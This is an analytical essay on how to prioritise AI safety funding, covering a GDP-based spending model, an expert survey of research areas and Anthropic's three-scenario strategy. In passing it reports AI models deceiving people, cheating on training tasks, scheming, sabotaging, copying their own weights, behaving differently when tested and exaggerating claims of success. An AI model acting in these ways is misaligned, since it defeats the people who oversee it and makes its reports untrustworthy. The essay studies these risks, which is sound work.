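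One per cent of American GDP is more than $310 billion a year. That is about 3,000 times global AI safety spending in 2024, as estimated in *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (Impatient_Longtermist, 2025). (An OOM, or order of magnitude, is a factor of ten.) Nobody knows whether research could absorb that much money, especially since training researchers takes years.

Jones counts more than research as spending, though. The 4% of GDP "spent" on Covid was mostly lost economic activity, and Jones lists slowing AI among the possible ways to reduce the risk. That delay could easily cost hundreds of billions of dollars even if no researchers were hired. Lashkari points out that most proposals for reducing the risk would also affect how AI develops, which makes it hard to treat safety spending as a separate choice.

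Jones has no data on how well either kind of spending works. For a talk in July 2025, Jones reached the same 1.8% with a risk ten times lower and an η ten times higher, and listed the evidence on effectiveness as an open question. The risk function also assumes that more money always means less risk, so it doesn't allow for badly chosen projects that make things worse.

The shape of the function matters most for small budgets. With Jones's baseline values and American GDP, $1 billion reduces the risk of extinction by about one in 9 million, and the next billion reduces it by almost exactly as much. If returns are logarithmic, each doubling of the budget has the same effect, and a field's budget that starts at $100 million doubles more than three times with the first extra billion but less than once with the next. The corrected result of zero therefore depends on assuming that there are no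 cheap opportunities to take first.

A simple test of smaller budgets avoids that assumption. Jones values an American life at $7.5 million, after a reduction to allow for the years before the danger arrives. At that value, spending $1 billion to protect 340 million Americans is worthwhile if it reduces the risk by more than about one in 2.5 million. A research programme could pass that test even if spending 1% of GDP would be a waste.

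The model doesn't show how a funder should divide the money, because it has a single sum, x, and a single measure of how well that spending works, ξ, for everything from interpretability to treaties. To choose between two programmes, a funder needs a separate curve for each. The choice also affects the best total budget, which doesn't always rise with ξ. In Jones's results, raising ξ from 20% to 50% increases the best budget from 7.2% to 15.8% of GDP, but raising it to 80% lowers the budget to 12.5%, because less money is then enough to address the risk.

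### The price of a life

Governments don't seem to value protection from extinction as highly as Jones does. Chevalier (2025), in *Existential AI risk*, agrees that society should invest significantly in reducing the risk from AI, but compares the value Jones puts on a life with what the United States has paid for defence against asteroids. By a rough estimate, spending about $3 billion halved the danger from asteroids. That implies a value of $0.75 million for each American life, a tenth of Jones's $7.5 million. At the lower value, even Jones's original baseline gives a budget of zero.

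People may care less about extinction than about the same number of separate deaths, or they may find tiny probabilities hard to judge. Chevalier also suggests that countries may leave others to pay, since everyone benefits when one country deflects an asteroid. If so, the low figure reflects a failure to cooperate and is a poor guide to what governments should spend.

A different objection is that the money could save far more lives elsewhere. Midtermist12, replying to Impatient_Longtermist's post on the Effective Altruism Forum, pointed out that charities recommended by GiveWell save a life for about $5,000, roughly 1/2,000 of $10 million. But $10 million is the most an American agency would pay to save a life, not the cost of saving one. A fair comparison would use the cost per life saved by AI safety work, which depends on tractability.

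At $5,000 per life, $1 billion saves 200,000 lives. To save as many of the 8 billion people now alive in expectation, $1 billion of AI safety work would have to reduce the risk of extinction by one in 40,000. That is more than 60 times the reduction needed to pass the test for an American agency, and more than 200 times the reduction assumed in Jones's baseline for the same money.

Impatient_Longtermist replied that Jones was writing for policymakers, who count American lives and use American values. Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, likewise argue that governments' ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophes, even if future generations count for nothing. This argument is a good answer if the money would otherwise go to American road safety, but it doesn't help a foundation that could give the same money to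 malaria prevention.

Midtermist12 also offered replies in defence of AI safety. One is that extinction would prevent future generations from existing. Jones's modest allowance for them only triples the value of survival, so closing a 200-fold gap would require giving much more weight to people who don't exist yet. Another is that the best health programmes can't grow without limit. At $5,000 a life, $310 billion would save 62 million people a year, roughly as many as die worldwide from all causes, so the cost per life would have to rise long before spending reached that level. This is a strong reply for a government deciding what to do with 1% of GDP, but a donor with $1 million can still save lives at about $5,000 each, and needs a reason to think that a particular safety project would do better.

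## Asking experts which research is important and tractable

A donor choosing between safety projects can ask the people who do the research. In an early attempt to compare problems, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, sorted the field into four groups: making models withstand attacks and rare events, monitoring them, aligning them, and protecting the wider systems around them. They rated the problems by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, did the same for problems linked to existential risks, which could permanently limit humanity's future. The ratings gave newcomers a starting point, but they were the opinions of only five people.

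Hendrycks and Mazeika also point out that good datasets and benchmarks make a research goal concrete, and so more tractable. A problem may get a low rating only because nobody has yet found a way to measure progress on it.

### The 2025 survey

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, surveyed a larger group. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and invited 515 specialists to rate them. Fifty-three did so between December 2024 and March 2025. Of those who said where they worked, about half were at universities and only one worked in government.

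Each expert chose the broad categories they knew about, then rated their agreement with two statements about each sub-area in those categories, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The importance statement was that resolving the sub-area's core challenges and implementing the resulting solutions "would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm" from AI, with severe harm defined as "loss of >100 lives or >$10 billion in economic impact". The tractability statement was that an additional targeted investment of about $10 million over the next two years "would lead to significant, measurable advancements in ...".

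O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the average mark for importance by the average mark for tractability and called the product "promise". The highest possible score is 25. These five areas came top, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Research area | Importance | Tractability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting which new abilities appear as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
| Testing models for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
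| Testing for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of being tested | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| Overseeing and monitoring AI agents | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 19.13 |

Six of the top ten areas were about evaluating dangerous capabilities, while general theories of how neural networks learn came near the bottom. All but one of the 53 respondents thought at least one area was both important and tractable. Forecasting ranked first, but one respondent worried that better forecasts would also help developers build more capable models, which could cancel the safety benefit.

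Interpretability, the subject of 35% of the safety papers in Silva and Oduro's count, had mixed rankings. Testing and applying interpretability methods ranked 13th out of 76, while tracing the features and circuits inside a network ranked 60th.

O'Brien and colleagues ranked only 76 areas because they dropped 29 that had fewer than three ratings on either question. The dropped areas included every one under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, so a funder can't use the ranking to choose between those subjects and the rest of safety. Tests of whether AI can automate AI research were also dropped.

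### Important, but too hard for $10 million

O'Brien and colleagues picked out eight areas as highly important but not tractable with that much money in two years:

| Research area | What it involves | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access control and interface hardening | Limiting who and what can reach a model's weights | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Supply-chain integrity | Checking that hardware and software come from where they should and are unaltered | 4.57 | 3.00 |
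| Mechanistic understanding of reasoning | Finding out how language models reason, and where they fail | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Preventing self-exfiltration | Stopping a model from copying its own weights elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Weight security and key management | Encrypting and storing weights safely | 4.50 | 3.25 |
| Confidential computing | Running models in protected hardware that keeps weights and data secret | 4.57 | 3.43 |
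| Detecting modified models or poisoned data | Finding sabotage of a model or its training data | 4.00 | 3.00 |
| Eliciting latent knowledge | Getting a model to reveal what it knows, even if its answers would otherwise hide it | 4.25 | 3.25 |

Six of these are security engineering and two are attempts to understand models deeply. But "not tractable" is a strong description of the ratings, because a 3 meant "neutral". The average rater was unsure what $10 million would achieve, but did not think the work was hopeless. Understanding how models reason is even among the survey's 15 most promising areas.

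The sharpest disagreement was over building AI systems whose safety can be formally verified. Twelve people rated this area, and the published averages and variances show roughly how they voted. On tractability, five gave a 5, three gave a 1 and only two gave a 3, so the average of 3.33 obscures how divided they were. On importance, seven or eight gave a 5 and three or four gave a 1 or 2.

The next most disputed areas were features and circuits, data-centre security, limiting models' ability to do harmful tasks, and making hardware tamper-proof. An average is a poor guide when experts disagree this much. If the optimists about verifiable systems are right, that area belongs at the top of the ranking, so a funder would be wise to find out why the two sides disagree before rejecting it.

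### What the tractability question measures

The three-factor method defines tractability by the effect of a proportional increase in resources. O'Brien and colleagues asked about a fixed sum, which makes their question partly about neglectedness. Ten million dollars over two years doubles the budget of a field that gets $5 million a year, but adds only 5% to a field that gets $100 million.

Those are the budgets of problems B and A in the earlier example, where B was only one-fifth as tractable. With logarithmic returns, the extra $10 million solves about 1.4% of B and 0.5% of A, so raters who know the budgets should give B the higher score. A funder who then multiplied that score by a separate neglectedness score would count neglectedness twice. Raters who don't know the budgets will probably rate only how hard the work seems.

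IAPS's *Expert Survey* did not ask how much money each area already gets, yet its summary describes dangerous-capability tests and work on multi-agent systems as underfunded for the risk involved. That may be true, but the claim needs evidence about budgets.

The two-year limit counts against slow fundamental work, which extra money can't always speed up. The word "measurable" makes this worse. A project with a 5% chance of solving a problem completely and a 95% chance of producing nothing could be the best use of the money, but an honest rater would disagree that it will lead to measurable progress in two years.

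Projects with high start-up costs are also at a disadvantage, because $10 million may be too little to start them. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that their limits disadvantage long or expensive projects, but they chose those limits to suit decisions that funders face soon. They recommend larger programmes, lasting two to five years, for securing AI systems and infrastructure. A low score therefore doesn't mean that a government with $200 million to spend should avoid an area. The question also favours tests and monitoring tools, which can show results quickly, so people who think the field already favours easy problems may see the same bias in the ranking.

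The tractability marks are forecasts for a two-year period that ends in early 2027. Researchers could then compare the marks with what happened in the areas that received funding, which would be more informative than asking experts for another set.

### How multiplying marks can mislead

Multiplying importance by tractability works for real quantities, such as lives and percentages. Marks out of five are not quantities in that sense. Take two invented areas:

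| | Area X | Area Y |
|---|---|---|
| Lives saved by solving the whole problem | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| Share of the problem solved by $10 million | 1% | 10% |
| Lives saved by $10 million | 10,000 | 100 |
| Importance mark | 5 | 4 |
| Tractability mark | 3 | 4 |
| Score | 15 | 16 |

Money spent on X does a hundred times as much good as money spent on Y, but Y gets the higher score, even though each rating is reasonable. Solving Y would save far more than 100 lives, so a rater can agree that it is important. X is a thousand times as important, but the rater can only score it one mark higher, "strongly agree" instead of "agree".

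The low threshold for severe harm adds to the problem. One expert can give an area a 5 because they think it could prevent human extinction, and another can give a different area a 5 because they think it could prevent a bad industrial accident.

The steep points scale that Gekker and colleagues used in their AI security agenda leaves more room for large differences, but it also lets a few top marks decide the result. In their example, seven experts give a project a 4 and three give it a 5. The project averages 37 points, compared with 10 if all ten experts had given it a 4.

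A survey could instead ask each expert for a number, such as how much $10 million would reduce the chance of a disaster. Many experts would find that very hard to answer, and the numbers might vary by a factor of a thousand. But a funder would at least see that uncertainty, which a five-point scale hides.

### Few raters, rating their own fields

The 53 respondents made 546 assessments, or about five for each of the 105 areas. Only three people rated the importance of the top-ranked area, and all of them gave it a 5. If a fourth person had given it a 3, its score would have been 19.13 and it would have tied for fourth. The result for overseeing agents is firmer because nine people rated it. The sixth-place ranking of detecting hidden capabilities is also firmer, because 16 people rated it and they disagreed less than the raters of any other area.

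Specialists were also judging their own subjects, a problem that more raters would not solve. O'Brien and colleagues began by inviting researchers whose papers they had used as examples of each area, then asked everyone to rate only the areas they knew. Researchers tend to think their own subject is important, which is often why they chose it. The survey was anonymous, so nobody can check how much this affected the ratings.

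If all specialists overrated their subjects equally, the ranking would still be right. But different groups rated different areas, and some groups are probably more optimistic than others. A gap of half a mark between weapons tests and data-centre security could therefore come from how optimistic the raters were, rather than from a difference in the research.

A much larger study gives a hint of how much the choice of raters can matter. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, done for MIT, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to assess 24 risks from AI over three rounds, and showed them one another's answers and reasons between rounds. Experts rated severity only for risks they had expertise in, but everyone chose three top concerns from the full list. Overreliance on AI came eighth among the top concerns but 20th for severity. The choice of raters may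 explain only part of that gap, because the questions also differed. A future survey of research areas could ask everyone to rate a few of the same areas, to find out which groups rate more generously.

### Whether the most important work is the hardest

Across all 76 areas in the IAPS survey, those rated more important also tended to be rated more tractable, with a correlation of about 0.5 (0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect match). The eight hard areas are exceptions to this pattern. However, the same people gave both ratings, and someone enthusiastic about an area is likely to rate it highly on both.

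Gekker and colleagues avoided this by asking one panel about importance and another about effort, and their results suggest the opposite. Irregular, the security company that produced the agenda with the research organisation RAND, writes in *Introducing AI Security Priorities* (2026) that many of the most important priorities "also rank among the hardest to execute".

The published scores partly support this. Dividing a project's importance by its cost-effectiveness gives a combined measure of how hard and how crowded it is. This ratio is about 4 for a public hub of security guides and about 2,000 for confidential computing. Nine of the ten most important projects have ratios above 200, while none of the other ten projects in the table has a ratio much above 60. The tenth, a method for auditing the security of AI companies, has a ratio of about 21. It looks unusually cost-effective for such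 an important project, though Irregular also sells auditing as a service.

Two limitations make this pattern less reliable. The agenda doesn't report existing effort separately, so confidential computing may do badly partly because many people already work on it. The table also covers only 20 of the 68 projects, chosen for ranking at or near the top for importance or cost-effectiveness. It therefore leaves out projects that were both unimportant and difficult, which exaggerates the contrast.

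The overlap between the two top tens is a better test. They share one project, according to the published scores. Two lists of ten drawn at random from 68 would share one or two, and these lists ought to share more because importance is part of the formula for cost-effectiveness. So the important projects probably do tend to be harder or more crowded. The IAPS raters and the agenda's panels also agree that protecting a model's weights, including with confidential computing, is important and difficult.

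The MIT study is less helpful because Saeri and colleagues assessed risks rather than research, and they acknowledge that they did not ask how tractable each risk was. They did ask experts for the chance of a catastrophe by 2030, such as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses. They asked for one estimate assuming that nobody adds measures against AI risks, and another assuming that companies and governments make pragmatic, cost-effective efforts to reduce them.

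Those efforts cut the estimated chance of catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, and from weapons and cyberattacks from 21% to 12%. The largest falls were for risks that started high, which might mean that the worst risks are easier to reduce. Saeri and colleagues give two other possible explanations: work on those risks may already be under way, or high estimates may have more room to fall. Their data can't show which explanation is right. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study for the public, nevertheless presents five pessimistic quotations from the panel as views on tractability.

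A large fall in estimated risk doesn't necessarily mean that a problem is tractable. The estimated chance of catastrophe from competition between AI developers drops by more than half, from 16.6% to 7%, although getting rivals to stop racing is notoriously hard. The scenario assumes that companies and governments make the effort, so it leaves out the difficulty of persuading them.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024), an earlier survey of AI researchers in general, found that most respondents thought alignment was an important problem and harder than other problems in AI, but they did not generally think it was more valuable to work on. Perhaps they felt that its difficulty cancelled out its importance. But safety was still a small part of AI research at the time, and this neglect could have made alignment the better choice for an extra researcher even if it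 was harder.

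## Anthropic's portfolio across easy, hard and impossible cases

A funder who doesn't trust any single estimate of tractability can prepare for several possibilities. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) is the best-known plan of this kind. The company thought making advanced AI safe could be anything from very easy to impossible, and divided that range into three scenarios.

### The three scenarios

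In the *optimistic* scenario, existing methods such as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and Constitutional AI are already largely sufficient. In RLHF, people rate a model's answers and training steers the model towards the kind they prefer. In Constitutional AI, an AI model does much of the rating by following written principles. The main dangers are then misuse, automation and shifts in power between countries. Anthropic said its safety research would matter less in this case, and that it might help policymakers instead.

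In the *intermediate* scenario, catastrophe is possible or even plausible, but a large scientific and engineering effort can prevent it. Anthropic would look for the risks, then develop safe ways to train powerful systems and share those methods with other developers. At the "medium-easy" end, improving methods like Constitutional AI would lead to a lot of progress. At the "medium-hard" end, Anthropic thought interpretability was the most promising approach.

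In the *pessimistic* scenario, people can't control a system that is much more capable than they are, so nobody should build one. Anthropic would collect evidence that safety methods don't work and raise the alarm. If the problem turned out to be nearly impossible, the world might halt AI progress while researchers kept trying.

Anthropic expected research to make the most difference in the intermediate scenario, because things go fairly well without the research in the optimistic scenario and no technique is good enough in the pessimistic one. But the company warned that a pessimistic scenario could look optimistic until very powerful systems exist. It said it should therefore assume it might be in a pessimistic scenario until it had enough evidence to the contrary.

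The statement gave no probabilities. When a reader on LessWrong asked for them, Chris Olah, one of Anthropic's founders, replied that there was no official figure, but staff opinions averaged out to roughly equal odds. He said there was "no real empirical evidence" either way.

### Making systems safer and testing whether they are safe

Anthropic divided its safety research into two kinds. "Alignment capabilities" research develops new ways of training models to be helpful, honest and harmless. "Alignment science" research, which includes red-teaming and interpretability, studies whether models are aligned, how well the training methods work and whether they will keep working on more capable systems. Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026) that Anthropic's interpretability team shifted its focus in December 2026 from fully explaining neural networks to safety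 work with nearer-term results.

If safety is easy, the techniques produce good systems and the tests confirm this. In the intermediate scenario, the techniques may prevent a catastrophe, and the tests show whether the remaining risk is low. In the pessimistic scenario, the techniques fail, but the tests provide evidence that could persuade other people to stop.

The two kinds of research also depend on each other. Olah pointed out that in many pessimistic scenarios, easy techniques seem to work and then fail in subtle or abrupt ways. Researchers can't study these failures until somebody has built the techniques.

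### When each kind of research is the better choice

An example with invented figures shows how the choice depends on the odds. Suppose that a laboratory can spend its whole budget on either kind of research, and that this would cut the risk of catastrophe by the following number of percentage points:

| | Optimistic | Intermediate | Pessimistic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technique research | 0 | 4 | 0 |
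| Research that tests for danger | 0 | 1 | 6 |

If i is the probability of the intermediate scenario and p is the probability of the pessimistic one, technique research cuts the risk by an expected 4i points and testing cuts it by an expected i + 6p points. Technique research is better when 4i > i + 6p, or p < i ÷ 2, which means the pessimistic scenario is less than half as likely as the intermediate one.

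| Chance of optimistic, intermediate, pessimistic | Technique research | Testing |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, 50%, 10% | 2.0 points | 1.1 points |
| 40%, 40%, 20% | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
| One third each | 1.3 points | 2.3 points |
| 10%, 30%, 60% | 1.2 points | 3.9 points |

The probability of the optimistic scenario affects how much the research is worth, but not which kind is better, so two people can disagree about whether AI is dangerous and still agree on how to divide a safety budget.

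If the two scenarios are equally likely, testing is clearly the better choice, but this depends heavily on the figure of 6 for testing in the pessimistic scenario. Testing doesn't make an unsafe system safe, so it reduces the risk in that scenario only if companies and governments act on the results. If they are half as likely to act as assumed, the figure falls to 3, and technique research is then better whenever the pessimistic scenario is the less likely of the two.

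Techniques might also do harm in the pessimistic scenario by making a dangerous system look safe. If they raise the risk there by 2 points, technique research stops being better once the pessimistic scenario is three-eighths as likely as the intermediate one.

### When to split the budget

Uncertainty about the scenario doesn't by itself justify a portfolio. If each dollar does as much good as the last, splitting the budget evenly between the two kinds of research produces the average of their results. If the scenarios are equally likely, that average is 1.8 points, compared with 2.3 points from spending everything on testing.

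Splitting the budget can be better if returns diminish. Suppose that spending half the budget on either kind of research achieves three-quarters of the effect of spending all of it. Then an even split gives 0.75 × (1.33 + 2.33) = 2.75 points, more than putting everything into testing. Under this assumption, splitting is better whenever neither kind of research is more than three times as good as the other. This condition holds when the pessimistic scenario is between one-eighteenth and 1.8 times as likely as the intermediate one.

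If the first half of the budget produces only 60% of the effect, the range is much narrower, from 0.28 to 0.83 times as likely. With equal odds, an even split then gives 2.2 points, and the laboratory should put everything into testing. So the case for a portfolio depends on both how quickly returns diminish and how uncertain people are.

The best way to divide a budget also depends on what others are funding. Anthropic noted that alignment techniques are often economically valuable, so companies have a reason to pay for them anyway. If others have already funded the most productive half of technique research, as may be the case, a charitable donor should favor testing, even if a company starting from nothing would split its budget evenly between the two.

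### What it would be worth to know the scenario

Suppose the laboratory could learn the scenario before spending anything. It would choose technique research in the intermediate scenario, for 4 points, and testing in the pessimistic one, for 6. Nothing it did would matter in the optimistic scenario. If the three scenarios are equally likely, it would average 3.3 points, one point more than it could expect from putting everything into testing without knowing the scenario. If returns don't diminish, it would come out ahead as long as it spent less than 30% of its budget on finding out.

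A laboratory that was already splitting its budget would gain less from learning the scenario, because hedging reduces how much it loses by being wrong. Under the three-quarters assumption, it expects 2.75 points without the information, so knowing the scenario adds only about 0.6.

A study's value would depend on which scenarios it could tell apart. A study that showed only whether the laboratory was in the optimistic scenario would add nothing in this example, because testing is the best choice whenever the intermediate and pessimistic scenarios are equally likely. A study that showed only whether it was in the intermediate scenario would be as good as complete knowledge. The laboratory would choose testing if the study ruled that scenario out, and would lose nothing by doing so even if the optimistic scenario was true.

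This applies only to dividing a research budget. For someone deciding whether to build a much more powerful system, confusing the optimistic and pessimistic scenarios could be the worst possible mistake.

### Betting on the worlds where effort matters

Anthropic's focus on the intermediate scenario relies on the general argument that the value of preparing for a scenario is its probability multiplied by the difference preparation would make. A likely scenario can therefore deserve little work if the work would change nothing.

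If a research programme doubles the odds of a good outcome whatever they were before, it raises the chance of success far more in middling cases than in cases where success or failure is nearly certain. A 50% chance rises to 67%, a gain of 17 percentage points, while a 1% chance rises to about 2% and a 99% chance to 99.5%. Olah made a similar argument for Anthropic's emphasis on relatively optimistic cases, where work might raise the chance of things going well from, say, 20% to 30%.

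Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long objected to how people use this kind of reasoning. They decide they are doomed unless some convenient assumption is true, so they plan as if it were true. Then they do the same with another assumption, and after a few rounds they are planning for a world that almost certainly isn't the real one. Yudkowsky argued in 2022 that good surprises do happen, but rarely the particular one a plan needs.

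Suppose a project would cut the risk by 20 points if three independent assumptions all held, and each has a 30% chance of holding. The chance that all three hold is only 2.7%, so the project's expected reduction is about half a point. A dull project that reliably cuts the risk by one point is nearly twice as good. Researchers who have spent months thinking about a world where the assumptions hold can easily forget to multiply by the 2.7%.

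Yudkowsky instead proposed judging plans by how much they improve humanity's odds of survival on a logarithmic scale, while still believing the true odds. On that scale, going from a 1% to a 2% chance of survival counts as much as going from 50% to 67%. This may help people stay motivated when they think survival is very unlikely, but it would be a bad way to divide money between scenarios, because the second improvement raises the probability of survival 17 times as much.

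Jeffrey Ladish thought the strategy was right but the attitude too gloomy. *Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (2022) borrows an idea from the card game Magic: The Gathering, where a losing player works out which cards could still win the game and plans around drawing one. Ladish warned against counting on "comfortable improbabilities", but thought it legitimate to work on something that *has* to succeed for humanity to survive, even if the rest of the plan is unlikely to work. Readers replied that people working on AI, unlike card players who know what is in the deck, don't know all the ways it could go well, and that someone who wrongly believes there is only one may do something drastic to bring it about.

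The argument from effort is sound as long as it accounts for how probable each scenario is. But the intermediate scenario is also convenient for Anthropic, because it is the one where a company that builds powerful AI and studies its safety is most useful. The company acknowledged that its work on AI development might bias its view of how fast AI would progress. A reader of the statement complained that with equal odds on every scenario, Anthropic could answer any objection to building larger models by pointing to a different one.

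### Actions that help in one scenario and harm in another

Research on safety techniques is fairly easy to combine with testing because neither does much damage in the scenario it wasn't meant for. Building more powerful models carries more risk. Anthropic argued that safety researchers need access to the most capable models, because the most serious problems may appear only near human level and some safety methods work only on large models. But it admitted that this research could speed up the arrival of dangerous technology.

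Readers who replied to Anthropic on LessWrong thought it had not faced the conflict between the easy and pessimistic scenarios. Building larger models quickly does little harm if alignment is easy, but it brings disaster closer if alignment is nearly impossible. One reader pointed out that even a one-in-three chance of the pessimistic scenario was a large risk to be accelerating towards.

A portfolio doesn't help here, because the laboratory can't scale up in one scenario and hold back in another without knowing which it is in. Suppose, again with invented figures, that scaling up cuts the risk by 3 points in the intermediate scenario, because it makes safety research better, and adds 5 points in the pessimistic one. If all three scenarios are equally likely, scaling up adds an average of 0.67 points. Scaling at half speed adds 0.33, which is still worse than not scaling at all. If the pessimistic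 scenario were less than 0.6 times as likely as the intermediate one, full speed would be best. Half speed can be best only if the benefits diminish faster than the harms.

A better response is to scale up until warning signs appear and then stop. Anthropic said it planned to commit publicly not to develop models beyond a certain level of capability unless they met safety standards, and to let an outside organisation evaluate them. This could work if the warning signs appear early enough. But a reader noted that after a slight increase in size, language models went from almost never adding three-digit numbers correctly to doing so about 80% of the time. If dangerous abilities arrive as abruptly, the first warning signs could appear only when the models are already dangerous.

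The same reader suggested that Anthropic could also get evidence by stopping scaling, trying to explain the abilities that had appeared between OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-4, and finding out whether anyone could have predicted them. The reader argued that if Anthropic couldn't understand the models it already had, it had little reason to expect to understand the next ones. But by stopping, Anthropic would have lost its place among the leading companies, and might have left the most capable models to developers who cared less about safety. The disagreement is partly about how much other companies would slow down if one careful company did.

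Letting each company judge for itself creates another problem. If several companies estimate the odds independently, some will be too optimistic by chance, and those will be the most willing to go ahead. The decision to scale up then reflects the most optimistic estimate rather than the average one.

### Measuring difficulty

Three scenarios are too few to guide the choice between particular methods. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* (2024) uses a ten-level scale, on which each level names the least demanding approach that would be enough to align powerful AI:

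| Level | What would be enough |
|---|---|
| 1 | Nothing special: models behave well by default |
| 2 | Careful human feedback |
| 3 | Human feedback plus AI feedback, as in Constitutional AI |
| 4 | Scalable oversight: AI helps people supervise work they couldn't judge alone |
| 5 | Scalable oversight, improved by AI systems doing research on it |
| 6 | Oversight that also uses advanced interpretability |
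| 7 | Experiments on contained but possibly catastrophic systems |
| 8 | A theory, worked out in advance, of how models generalise |
| 9 | A replacement for deep learning, the basis of current AI |
| 10 | Nothing: alignment is impossible |

Above level 3, good behaviour is no longer enough to show that a model is safe, because the model may have learned to please its supervisors instead of doing what they want. Above level 7, systems gain abilities so suddenly that methods tested on weaker systems stop working.

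The scale turns beliefs about difficulty into research priorities. People who think the low levels are most likely should improve existing methods first and move up later. Those whose beliefs are spread across the scale should put more into the middle levels and less into RLHF, which already gets plenty of investment. For those who expect levels 8 to 10, more work on RLHF may be harmful, because it makes AI more capable and hides failures that would otherwise alarm people. Even for them, an inadequate method may be worth developing if nobody else would do it or if a better method depends on it.

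Progress takes more effort at higher levels, and so does checking that the progress is real, because nobody can yet observe the worst failures in working systems. In the threshold model, hard problems in general also take more effort, but here the researchers may not even know when they have succeeded. A reader suggested that AI help could reduce the effort, as it did when AI feedback replaced some human feedback.

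One weakness is that the scale combines two things: how hard it is to align a given system, and how powerful a system the world needs for protection. Aligning an AI that improves cyber defence may be much easier than aligning one that runs much of the economy. *How difficult is AI Alignment?* combines them mainly because people who expect alignment to be hard usually also expect the world to need very powerful systems. But this is only a correlation between opinions, and a funder could reasonably believe that alignment is hard and that fairly modest systems would provide enough protection. The scale doesn't represent that view well.

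Other proposals would make measuring difficulty a priority. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) considers what the United States government should do if it took over the development of human-level AI. Its first recommendation is to assess how hard alignment is. Alignment is probably hard if models keep deceiving people, cheating on their training tasks and giving in to users who try to get round their safeguards, and probably easier if methods for preventing these faults keep working as models grow. The project would track these signs and keep the option of abandoning its race to build AI.

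The case for this research is strongest if losing control of AI can't be undone, since nobody could then learn from the first failure. It may also be easier to show that a problem is hard than to solve it. Researchers can look for early versions of a failure in weaker models, and a convincing example could change government policy even if nobody knows how to fix the problem.

Some organisations have moved in this direction. Apollo Research's *Apollo Update May 2026* (2026) reports that the organisation has shifted from testing models for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, to studying whether and how scheming will arise in future systems. Transformer describes work on "model organisms", in which researchers deliberately try to produce misaligned models. If that is easy, misalignment is more likely to appear by accident.

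Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* lists an early 2026 experiment in which Anthropic's usual pre-release checks caught a model trained to overtly sabotage the company. This is useful evidence about the checks, but overt saboteurs are easier to catch than covert ones. The intermediate and pessimistic scenarios differ mainly in what happens with a model that hides its intentions well.

### Which scenario the evidence favoured by 2026

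The most encouraging evidence came from Jan Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, which describes automated audits in which one AI model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the result. By this measure, Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September 2025, was much better aligned than the models Anthropic had released in May, and Opus 4.5, released in November, was better still. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached about the same level. Early in 2025, Leike had been nervous enough about misbehaving models to write an internal memo, which Leike says "didn't age well".

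A model that recognises a test might behave well only during the test. Anthropic found that one set of training data made Opus 4.5 much more likely to notice that it was being tested, and removed that data. The final model noticed less often and also misbehaved less, so Leike thinks this awareness explains only a small part of the improvement. He called the audits very imperfect but the best measure available.

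Other observers are less impressed. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, which focuses on Anthropic's models, describes sloppy work and exaggerated claims of success on tasks that are hard to check. It acknowledges that using AI for unusually difficult tasks makes these faults more common or easier to see. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) accepts that more capable models have also been better aligned, but argues that alignment isn't improving fast enough to match the rising stakes.

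Evan Hubinger agrees with Leike about current models but draws a more cautious conclusion. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* uses Olah's earlier scale, which compares the difficulty of alignment to that of great technical achievements. Hubinger expects researchers to succeed if alignment is as hard as building a steam engine, but the evidence doesn't rule out that it is about as hard as the Apollo programme. He doubts that it is as hard as P versus NP, a famous problem in theoretical computer science, though it could be nearly as hard.

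Hubinger also gave probabilities for three ways in which training could produce catastrophic misalignment:

- Learning to predict huge amounts of text could be enough by itself. Hubinger put this at 5–10% in early 2024 and had lowered it to 1–5% by November 2025.
- Further training could accidentally bring out a misaligned character that the model had learned from its data. The 2024 estimate was 10–15%. Researchers have seen this happen, but only with characters that were easy to catch.
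- Heavy training on long tasks, such as running a business, could reward models for seeking money and power. The 2024 estimate was 20–25%, and Hubinger still considered this the greatest worry because developers had done little training of that kind.

The good news was therefore mostly about the danger that Hubinger had always thought least likely.

A more optimistic reader replied that each model can help align the next, which will be only slightly more capable. Hubinger thought this might work, but warned that the gap between successive models grows if progress is exponential. A misaligned model could also make its successor loyal to it instead of to people. Even small chances of failure add up, since ten successive steps that are each 95% reliable have only about a 60% chance of all going well.

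In Anthropic's terms, Leike's position is closest to the medium-easy end of the intermediate scenario and Hubinger's to the medium-hard end.

The good results of 2025 may affect how to divide a budget less than they seem to. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the results had an 80% chance of occurring in the optimistic scenario and a 50% chance in each of the others. Starting from equal odds, the optimistic scenario rises to 44% and the other two fall to 28% each. In the earlier example, both kinds of research lose a sixth of their value, so testing remains the better choice by the same ratio. To change that ratio, researchers would need evidence that separates the intermediate scenario from the pessimistic one, such as success in aligning models whose work people can no longer check.

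## The charge that researchers choose the easy problems

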